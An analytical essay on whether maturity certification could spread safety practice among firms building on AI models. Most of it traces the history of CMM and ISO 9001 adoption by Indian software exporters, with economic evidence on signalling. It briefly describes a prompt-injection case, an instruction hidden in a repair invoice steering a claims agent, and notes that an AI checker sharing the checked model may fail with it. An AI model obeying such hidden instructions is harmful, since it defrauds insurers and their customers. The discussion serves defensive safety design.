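# Could process maturity certification spread safety practice among firms that build on AI models?

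## Maturity levels, certificates and the firms that build on AI models

Process maturity certification grades how an organisation works. An outside examiner checks whether the organisation has defined its processes, whether staff follow them, and whether it measures the results and makes changes based on them. The organisation then receives a certificate or a numbered level that it can show to customers. The best-known scheme is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a five-level scale that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing for the US military in 1986. Many Indian software exporters later adopted it, and a version for AI, CMMI AIM, followed in 2026.

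A few companies train the most capable AI models. Many more are AI integrators, which build a product or service on a model that another company trained, such as a tool that drafts contracts or an agent that answers a bank's customers. Maturity certification might be useful for this large and varied group. An integrator's safety practice is whatever it does to prevent harm from its system, such as testing it in the setting where people will use it, limiting what it may do, monitoring it and dealing with incidents. Whether graded certificates could spread these practices depends on what the certificates measure and why firms seek them.

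### Why integrators have safety work of their own

Integrators still have safety work to do, even though a model's developer has usually tested it before they receive it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why. Upstream safety concerns a model's general abilities, such as whether it could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Downstream safety concerns a system in its place of use. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can exert. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The robot's maker cannot choose between these controls without knowing where the robot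 will be used.

Test results also need context. Safety engineers often aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to talk a model out of its rules have succeeded in tens of per cent of trials, but McDermid and colleagues point out that the acceptable rate depends on the use. They also warn that if an AI checker runs on the same underlying model as the system it checks, both may fail in the same way at the same time. Only the firm that assembles the system is well placed to notice this problem.

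Updates are another difficulty. Safety engineers traditionally focused most of their scrutiny on the decision to deploy a system and reviewed later changes less closely. But an integrator's supplier may replace the model several times a year.

### From a purchasing problem to a ladder

The CMM grew out of the US Air Force's search in the 1980s for a better way to choose software contractors. The Air Force turned to the Software Engineering Institute, which Watts Humphrey joined from IBM in 1986. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalled a study of 17 major software procurements, covering all of an Air Force division's large systems. All had run late, by about 75 per cent on average, so a four-year contract took seven years. Humphrey told the Air Force that no selection method could find a good contractor when all of them were failing. He proposed identifying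 the practices that distinguish competent software work, so that buyers could check for them. By his own account, there was little evidence on what those practices were, and he relied mainly on what he had seen work on OS/360, a large IBM operating system.

The first result was a questionnaire. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) sorted yes-or-no questions by level. A project reached Level 2 with "yes" to at least 80 per cent of the Level 2 questions and 90 per cent of the starred ones. For each higher level, assessors applied the same pass marks to all the questions up to that level. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledged that these marks were arbitrary. "It was easy to cram for the test," a former manager at the defence contractor Westinghouse told Koch for *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004). This criticism is a little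 unfair to the design, because Humphrey and colleagues had called for a trained team to spend at least three working days on site and ask for supporting material. But users too often treated the questionnaire as the whole model, as the model's maintainers later complained.

The institute replaced it with a full description of good practice, *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991), and began to train and authorise lead appraisers. As Koch describes an appraisal, the lead appraiser heads a team of perhaps three to seven people from inside the company. They look for proof in a sample of projects, usually 10 to 30 per cent, and interview managers and developers in confidence over one to three weeks. The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) is a broader model that covers systems engineering as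 well as software. The institute planned to retire the original CMM by the end of 2005.

### The five levels, with an invented example

*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) was the version most firms encountered. It defines process maturity as the extent to which an organisation's process is explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled and effective.

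An invented firm can illustrate the levels. It employs 200 people and sells insurers an agent that reads a claim, compares it with the policy, pays small claims itself and passes the rest to a human adjuster. The agent runs on another company's model, and that company releases a new version every few months. Each new version is better at most things but may read an exclusion clause differently or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a repair invoice. The firm wants to find such problems before its customers do.

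Level 1, Initial, has no entry requirements. Staff improvise, and in a crisis they abandon any procedure they had. Their products often work because capable people rescue them, but they arrive late and over budget. At the claims firm, the engineer who built the agent tests the new version on a dozen claims she remembers and says it looks fine, and nobody tests it if she is on holiday.

To reach Level 2, Repeatable, an organisation must put basic management controls on each project. Its teams agree requirements with the customer, plan the work, track it against the plan, choose and supervise subcontractors, check that staff keep to the project's standards, and control the versions of what they produce. The claims team now keeps a file of 5,000 valid past claims, records which version of the model serves which insurer, and runs each new version on the file before switching to it. A colleague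 confirms that the run took place. Projects may apply these controls differently. Another team at the firm, which builds an agent for travel insurance, has its own file, which may be much smaller.

At Level 3, Defined, the organisation has one standard process for engineering and management, which each project adapts. A permanent group maintains the process. Staff receive training in their roles, groups coordinate their work, and colleagues review one another's output for defects. At the claims firm, re-testing is now a company procedure that specifies what triggers a re-test, which kinds of claim the file must contain, who signs off and how to go back to the old version. The travel team follows the same procedure, using travel claims.

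At Level 4, Managed, the organisation sets quantitative goals for quality, measures its processes across projects, and learns to tell a meaningful change from random variation. Suppose that over the last eight updates the agent wrongly refused between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent of the claims in the file, and the newest version wrongly refuses 2.3 per cent. Because that is outside the limits set from the earlier results, the staff hold the update while someone looks for the cause. Without that history, they might argue about whether 2.3 per cent is bad.

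An organisation at Level 5, Optimizing, uses its measurements to change the process. It analyses defects to prevent similar ones, tries out new methods under controlled conditions, and passes on what works. The claims firm traces the extra refusals to handwritten forms that the new version misreads. It adds a step that sends poor scans to a person, and adds the same step to the travel product. It also runs the old and new versions side by side on one insurer's live claims for a fortnight, to see whether this catches errors that the file misses.

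To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal in every area that the level covers, 18 areas in total by Level 5. Firms can use practices from higher levels early, and a Level 1 organisation may well benefit from peer review. Paulk and colleagues nevertheless argue against skipping levels, because processes without a foundation "fail at the very point they are needed most". For example, a statistical limit on wrongful refusals doesn't help if a project manager can skip the check when an insurer complains that an update is late. Paulk and colleagues estimated that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 would take several years in some cases, and that each later step would take about two years.

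In 1993 too few organisations had reached Levels 4 and 5 to generalise from, so the model's designers defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries. They also had large government contracts in mind and asked for professional judgement when applying the model in other settings, which would include a firm of 200 people.

A bigger reservation is that the CMM's goals are cost, schedule, functionality and quality, and preventing harm is not a separate goal. If nobody at the claims firm puts an invoice with a hidden instruction into the test file, the firm can be at Level 5 with excellent statistics even though any competent fraudster can steer its agent. An official of the Software Engineering Institute told Koch that a Level 5 organisation can produce software that "might be garbage". A high level means that an organisation controls its work well in pursuit of the goals it has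 set, so safety has to be one of those goals.

### How ISO 9001 differs

Many software firms first encountered a different kind of certificate, ISO 9001. This management system standard sets pass-or-fail requirements for how an organisation runs itself, and it applies to factories and service companies as much as to software firms. *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development* (Arora and Asundi, 1999) describes the requirements: a firm must have well-defined processes, document them and follow them, so that an external auditor can verify the documents and check that the firm follows them. The standard does not prescribe the processes, and one manager in Delhi told Arora and Asundi that a firm could therefore produce low-quality products quite consistently.

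The CMM is more detailed than ISO 9001, although it too leaves organisations to decide how to do the work. For example, the 1994 revision of ISO 9001 requires design reviews but lets a firm choose almost any form, whereas the CMM specifies peer reviews at Level 3 and lists work products that should go through them. Paulk (1995), in *How ISO 9001 Compares with the CMM*, counted about five pages of requirements in ISO 9001 and more than 500 pages in the CMM. In his reading, ISO 9001 sets the minimum for an acceptable quality system, while the CMM emphasises continuous improvement.

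In principle, a firm that met ISO 9001 would satisfy most of the goals of Level 2 and many of those of Level 3. Yet Paulk had heard in private that many Level 1 organisations held the certificate. He blamed the standard's abstract wording, which auditors interpreted in different ways, and some auditors knew little about software. Paulk was managing the next version of the CMM at the time and conceded that his preference for it might be biased. Even so, such a gap is plausible. The claims firm might satisfy an ISO auditor with a two-line procedure that tells an engineer to run a sample of claims after each update and file the result, as long as she always does it.

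ISO 9001 did better than the CMM on ready-made components, and this difference matters most to integrators. The guidance for applying ISO 9001 to software covers such components when a firm includes them in its own product. Paulk found only one minor practice on purchased software in the CMM, judged this inadequate, and filed a request to change the model. The CMM's rules on subcontractors cover software that a supplier writes to order, but a general-purpose AI model is much more like an off-the-shelf component. The 1993 CMM, applied literally, would therefore offer integrators the least help with the part of their product that they control least.

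### What a certificate might do

A certificate could affect safety by changing what firms do. The claims firm, for example, might write a proper re-testing procedure to reach Level 3, and later stop an update that it would once have let through. A certificate could also leave firms' work unchanged but reveal which ones were already careful, so that insurers can send them more business. Or it could make no difference to safety, if the firm obtains the certificate and its engineers carry on as before.

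In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) showed how a credential can reveal quality without improving it. He imagines an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are. Half of them, say, are worth 1 to the employer and the other half 2, and education doesn't change what they are worth. Education up to level *y* costs the weaker applicants *y* and the stronger ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants won't get the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so the threshold must be above 1. Stronger applicants will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

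The sorting can leave everyone worse off without changing output. If no credential were available, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a credential threshold of 1.5, the weaker applicants receive 1 and the stronger ones keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after their costs.

Signalling means obtaining a costly credential to show buyers a quality they cannot observe, and it works only if the credential costs good firms less than bad ones. A maturity level plausibly meets this condition. Koch put the price of an appraisal at about $100,000 and the cost of building the processes behind it at many times as much, and a firm that already works in an orderly way has paid for most of those processes. But Spence notes in a footnote that a credential may track one ability and not another. A firm that documents its work well may find an AI certificate cheap whether or not its agent is safe.

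Signalling makes the effects of certification hard to measure. If better firms are more likely to get certified, researchers who simply compare certified with uncertified firms will credit the certificate with differences that existed beforehand. Gao and Gopal (2007) found this selection effect in *To CMM or Not to CMM?*, which followed 66 Indian software vendors from 1997 to 2002. The more cost-effective and export-oriented firms were more likely to seek Level 3.

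Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the classic sociological account of the case in which nothing changes. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argue that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures in large part because the society around them regards these as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy whether or not they help with the work, and often they get in its way. Organisations therefore let their formal structure diverge from what people do each day, and managers rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. This is called decoupling, or box-ticking in everyday language, and it does not require bad intent. At the claims firm, the handbook contains a good re-testing procedure and every update has a form with a box for it, but the engineer ticks the box after trying only the dozen claims she remembers. Meyer and Rowan also observe that using accepted techniques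 protects an organisation against charges of negligence.

Decoupling also weakens signalling. If a careless firm can pass the examination on paperwork alone, the certificate costs it little more than it costs a careful firm, and Spence's condition fails.

Sales growth cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because buyers who trust a certificate will reward it in every case. Gao and Gopal propose looking at costs too. They reason that if exports rise after certification but operating costs do not fall, firms are mostly informing clients about themselves and have changed little internally. This test is sensible for efficiency but would mislead on safety, because an integrator that starts testing its agent properly will probably see its costs rise. Higher sales with unchanged costs are also as consistent with an empty certificate as with an honest signal, as long as buyers still trust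 the certificate.

Better evidence would come from measuring the harms that safety practice is supposed to prevent, such as wrongful refusals, serious defects or incidents. Researchers would need to follow firms before and after certification, compare them with similar firms that did not certify, and make unannounced visits to check whether daily work matches the written process.

| If the certificate... | Harm before certification | Harm after certification | Daily work on an unannounced visit |
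|---|---|---|---|
| changes practice | About the same as at other firms | Falls further than at other firms | Matches the written process, and did not before |
| reveals firms that were already good | Already lower | Stays lower, with no further gain | Matches the written process, as it did before |
| does neither | No lower | No change that other firms do not share | Departs from the written process |

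Real firms will mix these patterns, and timing can make them harder to tell apart. A firm may spend two years preparing for an appraisal, so its work could improve well before the certificate arrives, and a baseline measured only a month earlier would miss the whole effect. The most useful cases may be those in which a large buyer suddenly makes a certificate compulsory. Firms that would never have volunteered then have to obtain one, which weakens the selection effect. But these firms also have the strongest reason to meet the requirements on paper without changing how they work.

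## Indian software firms and ISO 9001 in the 1990s

Indian software firms began adopting ISO 9001 in the early 1990s, when their industry was small and little known abroad. They mainly wrote custom software for companies in the United States and Europe. Kumar (2001), in *Indian Software Industry Development in International and National Development Perspective*, put the industry's revenue at about $200 million in 1989-90 and $8.3 billion in 2000-01, when exports made up roughly three quarters of it.

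At first these firms mostly sold labour. In 1988 Indian programmers did 90 per cent of export work at the client's site, which critics called "body-shopping". By Kumar's figures, that share fell to 66 per cent in 1995 and 56 per cent in 2000-01, as firms did more of the work in India. Clients have to take much more on trust when a firm on another continent runs the project than when they can watch the programmers in their own offices.

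Arora and Asundi collected data on 95 Indian software firms, most of them heavily dependent on exports. In 1997 the median firm had 200 software staff and revenue of $3.1 million, although a few very large firms raised the averages to 482 staff and $11.7 million. Many of the firms were young and growing fast. Most potential clients in the United States and Europe lacked confidence in them, and the typical firm had little with which to earn their trust.

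The industry's trade body, the National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM), counted 16 firms with a quality certificate in 1994-95, 30 in 1995-96, 58 in 1996-97 and 89 in 1997-98. In 1994-95, 137 firms told NASSCOM that they planned to obtain a certificate within two years, but the number of certified firms had risen by only 42 by 1996-97. Perhaps the preparation took longer than managers expected, or perhaps announcing a plan was an easy way to appear serious about quality. By March 2001, according to Kumar, 250 Indian software companies held certificates in the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001.

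### Why firms wanted the certificate

Arora and Asundi visited more than 20 firms in India between late 1997 and 1999, usually interviewing the chief executive or another senior manager. They also telephoned 12 American clients to ask how much certificates mattered in choosing suppliers. The Indian firms had arranged those calls, so the clients were probably more satisfied than most, but Arora and Asundi found them candid about their suppliers' weaknesses.

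Almost every manager described the certificate as a way to market the firm overseas. A senior consultant who audited firms for certification said the certificate got them a "foot in the door". Some managers also believed European customers required it. Many who expected it to raise profits could not say how, beyond bringing in more business.

The Indian government also offered firms incentives for certification. These were part of what Arora, Arunachalam and colleagues (2001), in *The Indian software services industry*, call a mixture of "benign neglect and active encouragement" from a normally intrusive state. NASSCOM, the industry's trade association, campaigned for certification and proposed that every firm with more than ten employees be certified by 2000.

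Olken's (2008) lecture notes, *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, describe a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which buyers know only a little about each seller's past, so they judge it partly by its group's reputation. If the group has a bad name, an honest newcomer cannot stand out and may not find it worthwhile to behave well. On this reasoning, a better reputation for Indian software would help all of NASSCOM's members, which gives the trade body a reason to want it that a single firm lacks.

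But if every firm were certified, the certificate would also lose its value as a signal, because it could no longer distinguish one firm from another. Some managers told Arora and Asundi in 1999 that this was already happening. They didn't have data from enough years to test it, and they counted only firms that had certified by 1996, before the certificate became common.

An ISO 9001 audit cost about $1,000 a day and took about four days for a company of 200 people, so the total was roughly $4,000. A fee that small would deter hardly any firms, so only the work of preparing for the audit could have kept careless ones out. Arora and Asundi had no measure of what that work cost.

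A couple of firms saw no need for certification. One developed its own products and also worked for Microsoft. Its founder said that "Bill (Gates) laughs at CMM", and he thought product development was too fluid for formal documents and sign-offs. He also had long-standing ties with Microsoft, and a firm has little need to signal its quality to a main customer that already knows it.

### Price, size and the 95 firms

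Arora and Asundi wanted to know whether certificates improved firms' work or only attracted customers. They could not measure defects, and about half the firms were small, privately held companies that did not disclose their profits. They did have revenue and staff figures, which NASSCOM collected and managers considered reliable.

Their method starts from the fact that a firm's revenue, *R*, equals the average price it earns per worker, *P*, multiplied by its number of workers, *N*. Taking logarithms gives

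log *R* = log *P* + log *N*.

Any proportional change in revenue therefore divides into a change in price and a change in the number of workers. For example, a firm with 200 workers that earns $20,000 from each has revenue of $4 million. If certification improves its work and clients pay 10 per cent more, revenue rises to $4.4 million with the same 200 workers, which Arora and Asundi call the quality effect. If certification only brings in more clients, the firm hires 20 more workers, charges clients the old price, and again earns $4.4 million, which they call the signalling effect.

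The study estimated two equations together. The first related a firm's staff numbers to how long it had held ISO 9001 certification, its average revenue per worker, its size in 1992, its age and other characteristics. The second related its revenue to how long it had been certified, its current staff numbers and further characteristics. Because the second equation controls for staff numbers, any effect of certification on revenue in that equation must come through price.

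Arora and Asundi did this in two ways. They first took each firm's certification as given, then tried to correct for the possibility that firms with better prospects were more likely to certify. The table shows the differences associated with one additional year of certification under each method. The last three rows are calculated for the median firm.

| One additional certified year | Certification taken as given | Corrected for firms' choice to certify |
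|---|---|---|
| Effect on log of staff | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Direct effect on log of revenue, at a given size | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Extra staff | 62 | 117 |
| Extra revenue | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Extra revenue per worker, through greater size | $1,400 | $3,000 |

The revenue figures follow almost exactly from the two effects and the relationship between staff and revenue. Under the first method, a 1 per cent increase in staff went with an increase of about 1.34 per cent in revenue. The total effect on the log of revenue is therefore 1.34 × 0.29 − 0.02, or about 0.37, which is a rise of 45 per cent, or $1.4 million on a base of $3.1 million. Under the second method, the corresponding increase is 1.56 per cent, the total effect is about 0.75, and revenue more than doubles.

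Nearly all of this effect comes through firm size. Both direct effects on price are slightly negative, but well within the margin of error of zero. Any gain in price was indirect. Larger firms seemed to earn more per worker, possibly because they could take on larger and more complex projects. That would add 7 to 15 per cent to the median rate of $21,000. This gain is also uncertain, because neither estimate (1.34 or 1.56) differs reliably from 1, the value at which a firm's size would not affect its price.

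### Whether the certificate caused the growth

Arora and Asundi wrote that the effects were larger than they had expected, especially under the second method. The estimates imply that one extra year with a certificate would more than double the median firm's revenue, in an industry that was growing by around 50 per cent a year. If the effect had been that large, few managers would have delayed getting a certificate.

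The second method uses instruments, which are variables that affect whether a firm certifies but are otherwise unrelated to its size. If firms with a characteristic that makes certification more likely are also bigger, the certificate must be the reason. Arora and Asundi's two instruments were whether a firm's shares traded publicly and whether it started after 1992. A listed firm may want a certificate to impress investors, and a firm that started when ISO 9001 was already prominent would probably certify earlier in its life.

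Public listing is a doubtful instrument because successful firms are more likely to list. Arora and Asundi also suggest that listed firms may have better resources, which could help them grow with or without a certificate. Access to the stock market may, however, have mattered less than it would in manufacturing, since banks were willing to lend to software service firms and hardly any manager mentioned finance as an important problem. But a listing could still impress foreign clients directly.

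The other difficulty is that the instruments barely predicted certification. After controlling for the other variables, listed firms had held certificates for longer, by a margin about twice its standard error, but starting after 1992 made no detectable difference. Neither instrument reliably predicted whether a firm had a certificate at all. Instruments this weak can give estimates that are far from the truth. Arora and Asundi ran a standard test of whether the two instruments gave conflicting estimates and found no sign that they did. But with 95 firms, the test could easily miss a problem, and it cannot detect a bias that both instruments share.

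The corrected estimate is hardest to believe in the yes-or-no version of the analysis, where the effect of certification on the log of staff is 2.55. Since *e* to the power of 2.55 is about 13, a certified firm would have about 13 times as many staff as a similar uncertified one, which is more than any plausible marketing advantage could produce. The direction of the correction is suspicious too. If stronger firms were more likely to certify, correcting for their existing advantage should have reduced the estimate, but it doubled the effect of a certified year. This could have happened because firms with poor prospects were the keenest to certify, but weak instruments seem a better explanation.

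The first method, by contrast, makes no allowance for firms' reasons for certifying. Older, larger, listed and export-oriented firms were the most likely to hold certificates. The equation includes each firm's size in 1992, which helps, but it cannot account for ambition, good management or a promising set of clients. The sample may also affect the result. It included 47 certified firms, when NASSCOM counted 58 in the whole industry, so it contained most of the certified firms but a much smaller share of the uncertified ones, limited to those with reasonably complete records.

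The figure of 62 extra staff therefore works better as a description of certified firms than as a measure of what certification caused. The interviews are separate evidence that certificates won some business, but it is unknown how much of the growth the certificates caused.

### Why better work earned little

Certified firms may have worked better than others even though certification had almost no effect on price. Most managers admitted that clients rarely agreed to pay more for higher quality, and clients confirmed this when pressed. Clients instead rewarded good suppliers with more contracts. Better work would then lead to growth, which would count as signalling under the method.

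A shift in where the work was done could also hide a rise in price. The industry's rule of thumb was that a programmer at the client's site brought in about $90,000 a year and one in India about $30,000. At those rates, a firm with 20 people abroad and 80 in India would earn $4.2 million, or $42,000 per worker. If its clients came to trust it enough to let ten of the people abroad work from India, revenue would fall to $3.6 million, or $36,000 per worker. The firm would be better off, because offshore work was more profitable, but its price, measured as revenue per worker, would appear to have dropped by 14 per cent. Arora and Asundi doubted that this distorted their results much, because only one of the firms they interviewed said that certification had helped it move work to India.

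Clients had good reasons not to pay for quality. They usually worked out the requirements and overall design themselves, and gave Indian firms the detailed design, the coding and some of the testing. Errors in the overall design are expensive because they may go unnoticed until much of the system is built, while coding errors are easier to find and fix. Arora and colleagues likewise describe most of India's software exports as fairly mundane work, such as low-level programming and maintenance.

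Most clients also ran their own acceptance tests on the delivered software before using it, which could catch many of the coding errors left by a careless supplier. The American firms told Arora and Asundi that they did not outsource projects that were critical to their business or at the frontier of technology. Because these practices limited the risks, a buyer could use the certificate to decide which unfamiliar firms to consider and rely on its own tests to decide whether the software was good enough. It therefore had little need to find out whether the certificate reflected how the supplier worked.

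A couple of Indian software firms had started to earn bonuses for better and more timely work. The head of quality assurance at a large Bangalore firm said that clients were moving towards bonus and penalty clauses tied to measures of quality and productivity, and that his firm sometimes proposed them itself. Only a small percentage of projects had such clauses.

### Reputation and the cost of overruns

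Contracts are further evidence of what buyers believed. In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) studied 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms to learn how a firm's reputation affected its contracts and who paid for cost overruns.

If a firm estimates that a project will cost $100,000 and it costs $125,000, the firm bears the extra $25,000 under a fixed-price contract. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client bears it, because the client pays for the hours worked. Olken explains in his notes on the study that nobody knows how difficult customised software will be until the work starts, and that each side can blame the other for delays. Courts are therefore little help. A fixed price protects the client from a supplier that is careless or pads its hours, but it also puts all the risk on the supplier and lets the client make unreasonable demands.

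Suppliers generally prefer to charge for time and materials. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* cites earlier findings that offshore vendors earned higher average profits on such contracts. But clients should agree to such contracts only with suppliers they trust. Banerjee and Duflo's model therefore predicts more time-and-materials contracts for older firms, firms working again with the same client and firms working for a parent company. Age matters because bad firms that win no repeat business eventually close, so the survivors are better on average.

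Banerjee and Duflo found that the original contracts and the final outcomes, after any renegotiation, varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. Arora and Asundi, who had read a 1998 draft of the paper, report that younger firms accepted more fixed-price contracts and paid a larger share of overruns on time-and-materials contracts. In effect, young firms bore more of the cost of overruns to establish a reputation.

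The certificate had only a small average effect on the share of overruns that firms paid. The effect was larger among young firms, and those with ISO 9001 got terms closer to those of older firms. Buyers may have treated a certificate as a partial substitute for a track record, which would make it most useful to firms without one. Or the young firms that certified may have been better in ways that clients could see for themselves. Either way, the contracts reflect how much clients trusted a firm, which may be more than it deserved.

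Rathinam (2004), in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, says a client needs to know whether a supplier can do the work and whether it will behave honestly once it has the contract. He argues that a certificate can be evidence of ability, but that only age and repeated dealings are evidence of conduct. His data are thin support for a claim about software, since they cover 48 contracts at one technology park in Kerala, about 30 per cent of them for business and medical transcription. The distinction is still useful, because an auditor on a four-day visit can check that a procedure exists and look at some records, while a client learns over years whether the supplier follows it when a deadline is close.

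### Firms that changed how they worked

Most firms saw certification as a "marketing ploy", in Arora and Asundi's words, but some, mainly larger firms that had held the certificate for some time, later adopted more systematic ways of developing software. Their managers could name specific benefits: fewer defects, less rework, and better estimates of the time and staff a project would need, which helped the firms bid.

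Indian software firms also valued documented processes because their staff kept changing. Annual turnover of 20 per cent or more was normal in the industry, and firms had to replace those who left while also hiring enough to grow. At a large firm in Delhi, managers said written methods had helped when experienced people left a team and less experienced people joined. The head of quality assurance in Bangalore thought it "unimaginable to manage even simple projects without good established processes" at such rates of growth and recruitment. Well-defined processes also let a firm use more junior programmers, who were cheaper and easier to find.

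This is the best evidence that the practice sometimes followed the certificate, but it is limited. Quality managers have an incentive to praise quality programmes, and few of those interviewed mentioned help with growth. Arora and Asundi thought this benefit probably went only to firms with a continuing quality programme.

Indian software firms might have improved their processes without ISO 9001. In *Multinational firms and the evolution of the Indian software industry*, Athreye (2003) argues that competition drove the change. Foreign companies hired from the same pool of programmers, which raised labour costs, while rivalry for contracts held down the prices Indian firms could charge. Indian firms responded by managing project teams better and standardising procedures where they could. If so, they had reason to document their methods even if no buyer asked for a certificate, and ISO 9001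 may have added little more than a format for the documents and a deadline for writing them.

Certification could still have helped such firms get started, because preparing for the audit gave them an occasion to find and adopt established good practice. A very large fraction of the Indian firms that obtained a more demanding certificate, such as a CMM level, had started with ISO 9001.

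## Indian exporters and the Capability Maturity Model, 1993 to 2004

The first organisation in India to reach Level 5 of the CMM was a software centre owned by the American company Motorola. Motorola set it up in Bangalore in 1991, according to Computerworld's *'Made in India' a New Sign of Software Quality*. Paulk, Goldenson and colleagues (2001), in *The 2001 High Maturity Survey*, date the centre's Level 5 appraisal to November 1993 and note that Motorola had made high process maturity a business objective from the start. Navyug Mohnot, who headed the quality consultancy QAI India, called it the second Level 5 unit in the world, after one at NASA, and in *Why “India Inside” Spells Quality* (2003) credited it with giving the Indian quality movement its real impetus.

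If so, the impetus was slow to take effect. In Paulk and colleagues' list of organisations at Levels 4 and 5, the next Indian one to reach Level 5 was a division of Wipro, in December 1998. Two centres of a Citicorp software company had reached Level 4 in 1995, but most firms stayed with ISO 9001. Pankaj Jalote, who led Infosys's move from ISO to the CMM as its vice-president for quality, said in Dataquest's *‘Everybody wants to know India’s magic formula’* that many firms concluded between 1996 and 1998 that ISO had outlived its usefulness.

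After that the CMM spread very quickly. The list includes 36 Indian organisations at Level 5. One has an appraisal date in 1993, one in 1998, 13 in 1999, 20 in 2000 and one in early 2001. Tata Consultancy Services accounts for 12 of the 36 because it had its centres appraised separately between April 1999 and February 2001. Two of those centres were named after American clients, HP and US West.

Infosys is missing from the list, which names only organisations that agreed to appear. Infosys received its first Level 5 rating under CMMI, the CMM's successor, in June 2002, according to domain-b's *Infosys uses CMMI Level 5 to tone up methodologies, process* (2003). A further appraisal in 2003 covered development centres in India and several client sites in the United States.

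### How many of the Level 5 organisations were Indian

The Software Engineering Institute knew of seven Level 5 organisations worldwide at the time of its 1998 survey and 21 a year later. By May 2001 it knew of 61, of which 39 were in India. The Indian share is higher in three counts from 2003. Computerworld's *What's in a CMM rating?* attributes its figures to the institute and the research firm Gartner. The trade paper DQWeek gives slightly larger figures, and Mohnot gives the largest.

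| Count | In India | Worldwide | Indian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations known to the institute, May 2001 | 39 | 61 | 64% |
| Companies that publicly acknowledged Level 5 (Computerworld) | about 50 | about 70 | 71% |
| "Certified companies" (DQWeek) | 53 | 74 | 72% |
| "Software centers" (Mohnot) | 60 | 80 | 75% |

The 2003 figures differ at least partly because Mohnot counted centres and the other two counted companies, which can have several centres each. The 36 Indian entries on the 2001 list, for example, belong to about 22 companies. Some organisations also kept their ratings private, so a count of public claims would be lower. But the labels may not be exact, since journalists could easily have described a list of centres as companies, and nobody audited the totals. The institute did not certify organisations or confirm the levels they reported, so organisations were able to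 make the exaggerated claims described later.

Counting companies instead of entries does not change India's share much, because American defence contractors also listed their divisions separately. Lockheed Martin alone had five Level 5 entries in 2001. India has 65 per cent of the published entries and about 73 per cent of the companies. Both figures include foreign-owned companies located in India, and the 22 companies include subsidiaries of Motorola, IBM and Philips as well as local firms.

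### How long the climb took and what it cost

Companies took seven years on average to get from Level 1 to Level 5, according to Koch. Gao and Gopal cite research published in 1997 that found the step from Level 2 to Level 3 took a mean of 24 months and cost a median of $1,375 per engineer. At that rate, a firm with 200 engineers would spend $275,000. The ISO 9001 audit fee was only $4,000, but that excludes the work of preparing. The CMM was probably the more expensive signal, and so potentially the more informative one.

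Organisations also had to keep devoting effort to their processes after reaching the higher maturity levels. Paulk and colleagues surveyed organisations at Levels 4 and 5 in 2001 and received 60 replies, 32 of them from India. The median organisation devoted 3 per cent of its effort to improving its processes and 7 per cent to quality assurance, equivalent to six and 14 people respectively in a firm of 200. New recruits received 17 days of induction training on average.

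Indian firms seem to have climbed much faster than the averages suggest. Gao and Gopal cite a 2004 study which found that Indian firms usually needed far less than 24 months per level. Motorola's centre went from nothing to Level 5 in about two years. Many of the firms that turned to the CMM between 1996 and 1998 were at or near Level 5 by 2000.

In *The Success of the SPI Efforts in India* (SPI is software process improvement), Jalote tried to explain this speed. He gave many reasons, based on his own experience and comments from industry leaders, but did not test any of them. In his account, engineers in their twenties had little attachment to older ways of working. Most had trained in other branches of engineering, where people expect to design something before building it and to measure the result. Low salaries made it cheap to assign staff to process work full time. Senior managers had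 often started out as programmers, and at several large companies the chief executive set the goals and checked progress.

Jalote thought the early adoption of ISO 9001 was probably the biggest factor. This would explain some of the gap with the seven-year average, because firms with that certificate had already done much of the work for Level 2. Large companies could also save time by reusing processes. Gao and Gopal note that when a certified firm opened a new centre, it usually installed the same processes there. The later Tata centres could therefore copy the processes of the earlier ones.

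The top levels may also have been easier to reach than their descriptions implied. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged continuing concerns about the consistency of Level 4 and 5 appraisals. They wrote that most organisations at those levels had first received their ratings under a "relaxed interpretation" of what it meant to manage work quantitatively. This was true of American organisations as well as Indian ones, so it cannot explain why Indian firms climbed faster, but it makes a quick climb weaker evidence that a firm changed its working habits.

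### Pressure from buyers and rivals

Export customers gave firms the most obvious reason to seek higher maturity levels. Jalote considered documented processes based on a recognised model one of the most important factors in persuading customers to let suppliers work from India. He also thought that firms wanted to compete on quality in the longer term, because rising Indian salaries meant they could not rely on low prices forever. By his account, the government played little part in this and put almost no money into process work.

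By 2004 some buyers required suppliers to be at Level 5, the top level. The chief information officer of Guardian Life Insurance told Koch that Level 5 was "a condition of getting into the game", although he would still consider some start-ups at Level 3 or 4. The chief information officer of Farmers Insurance ordered staff to use only Level 5 suppliers.

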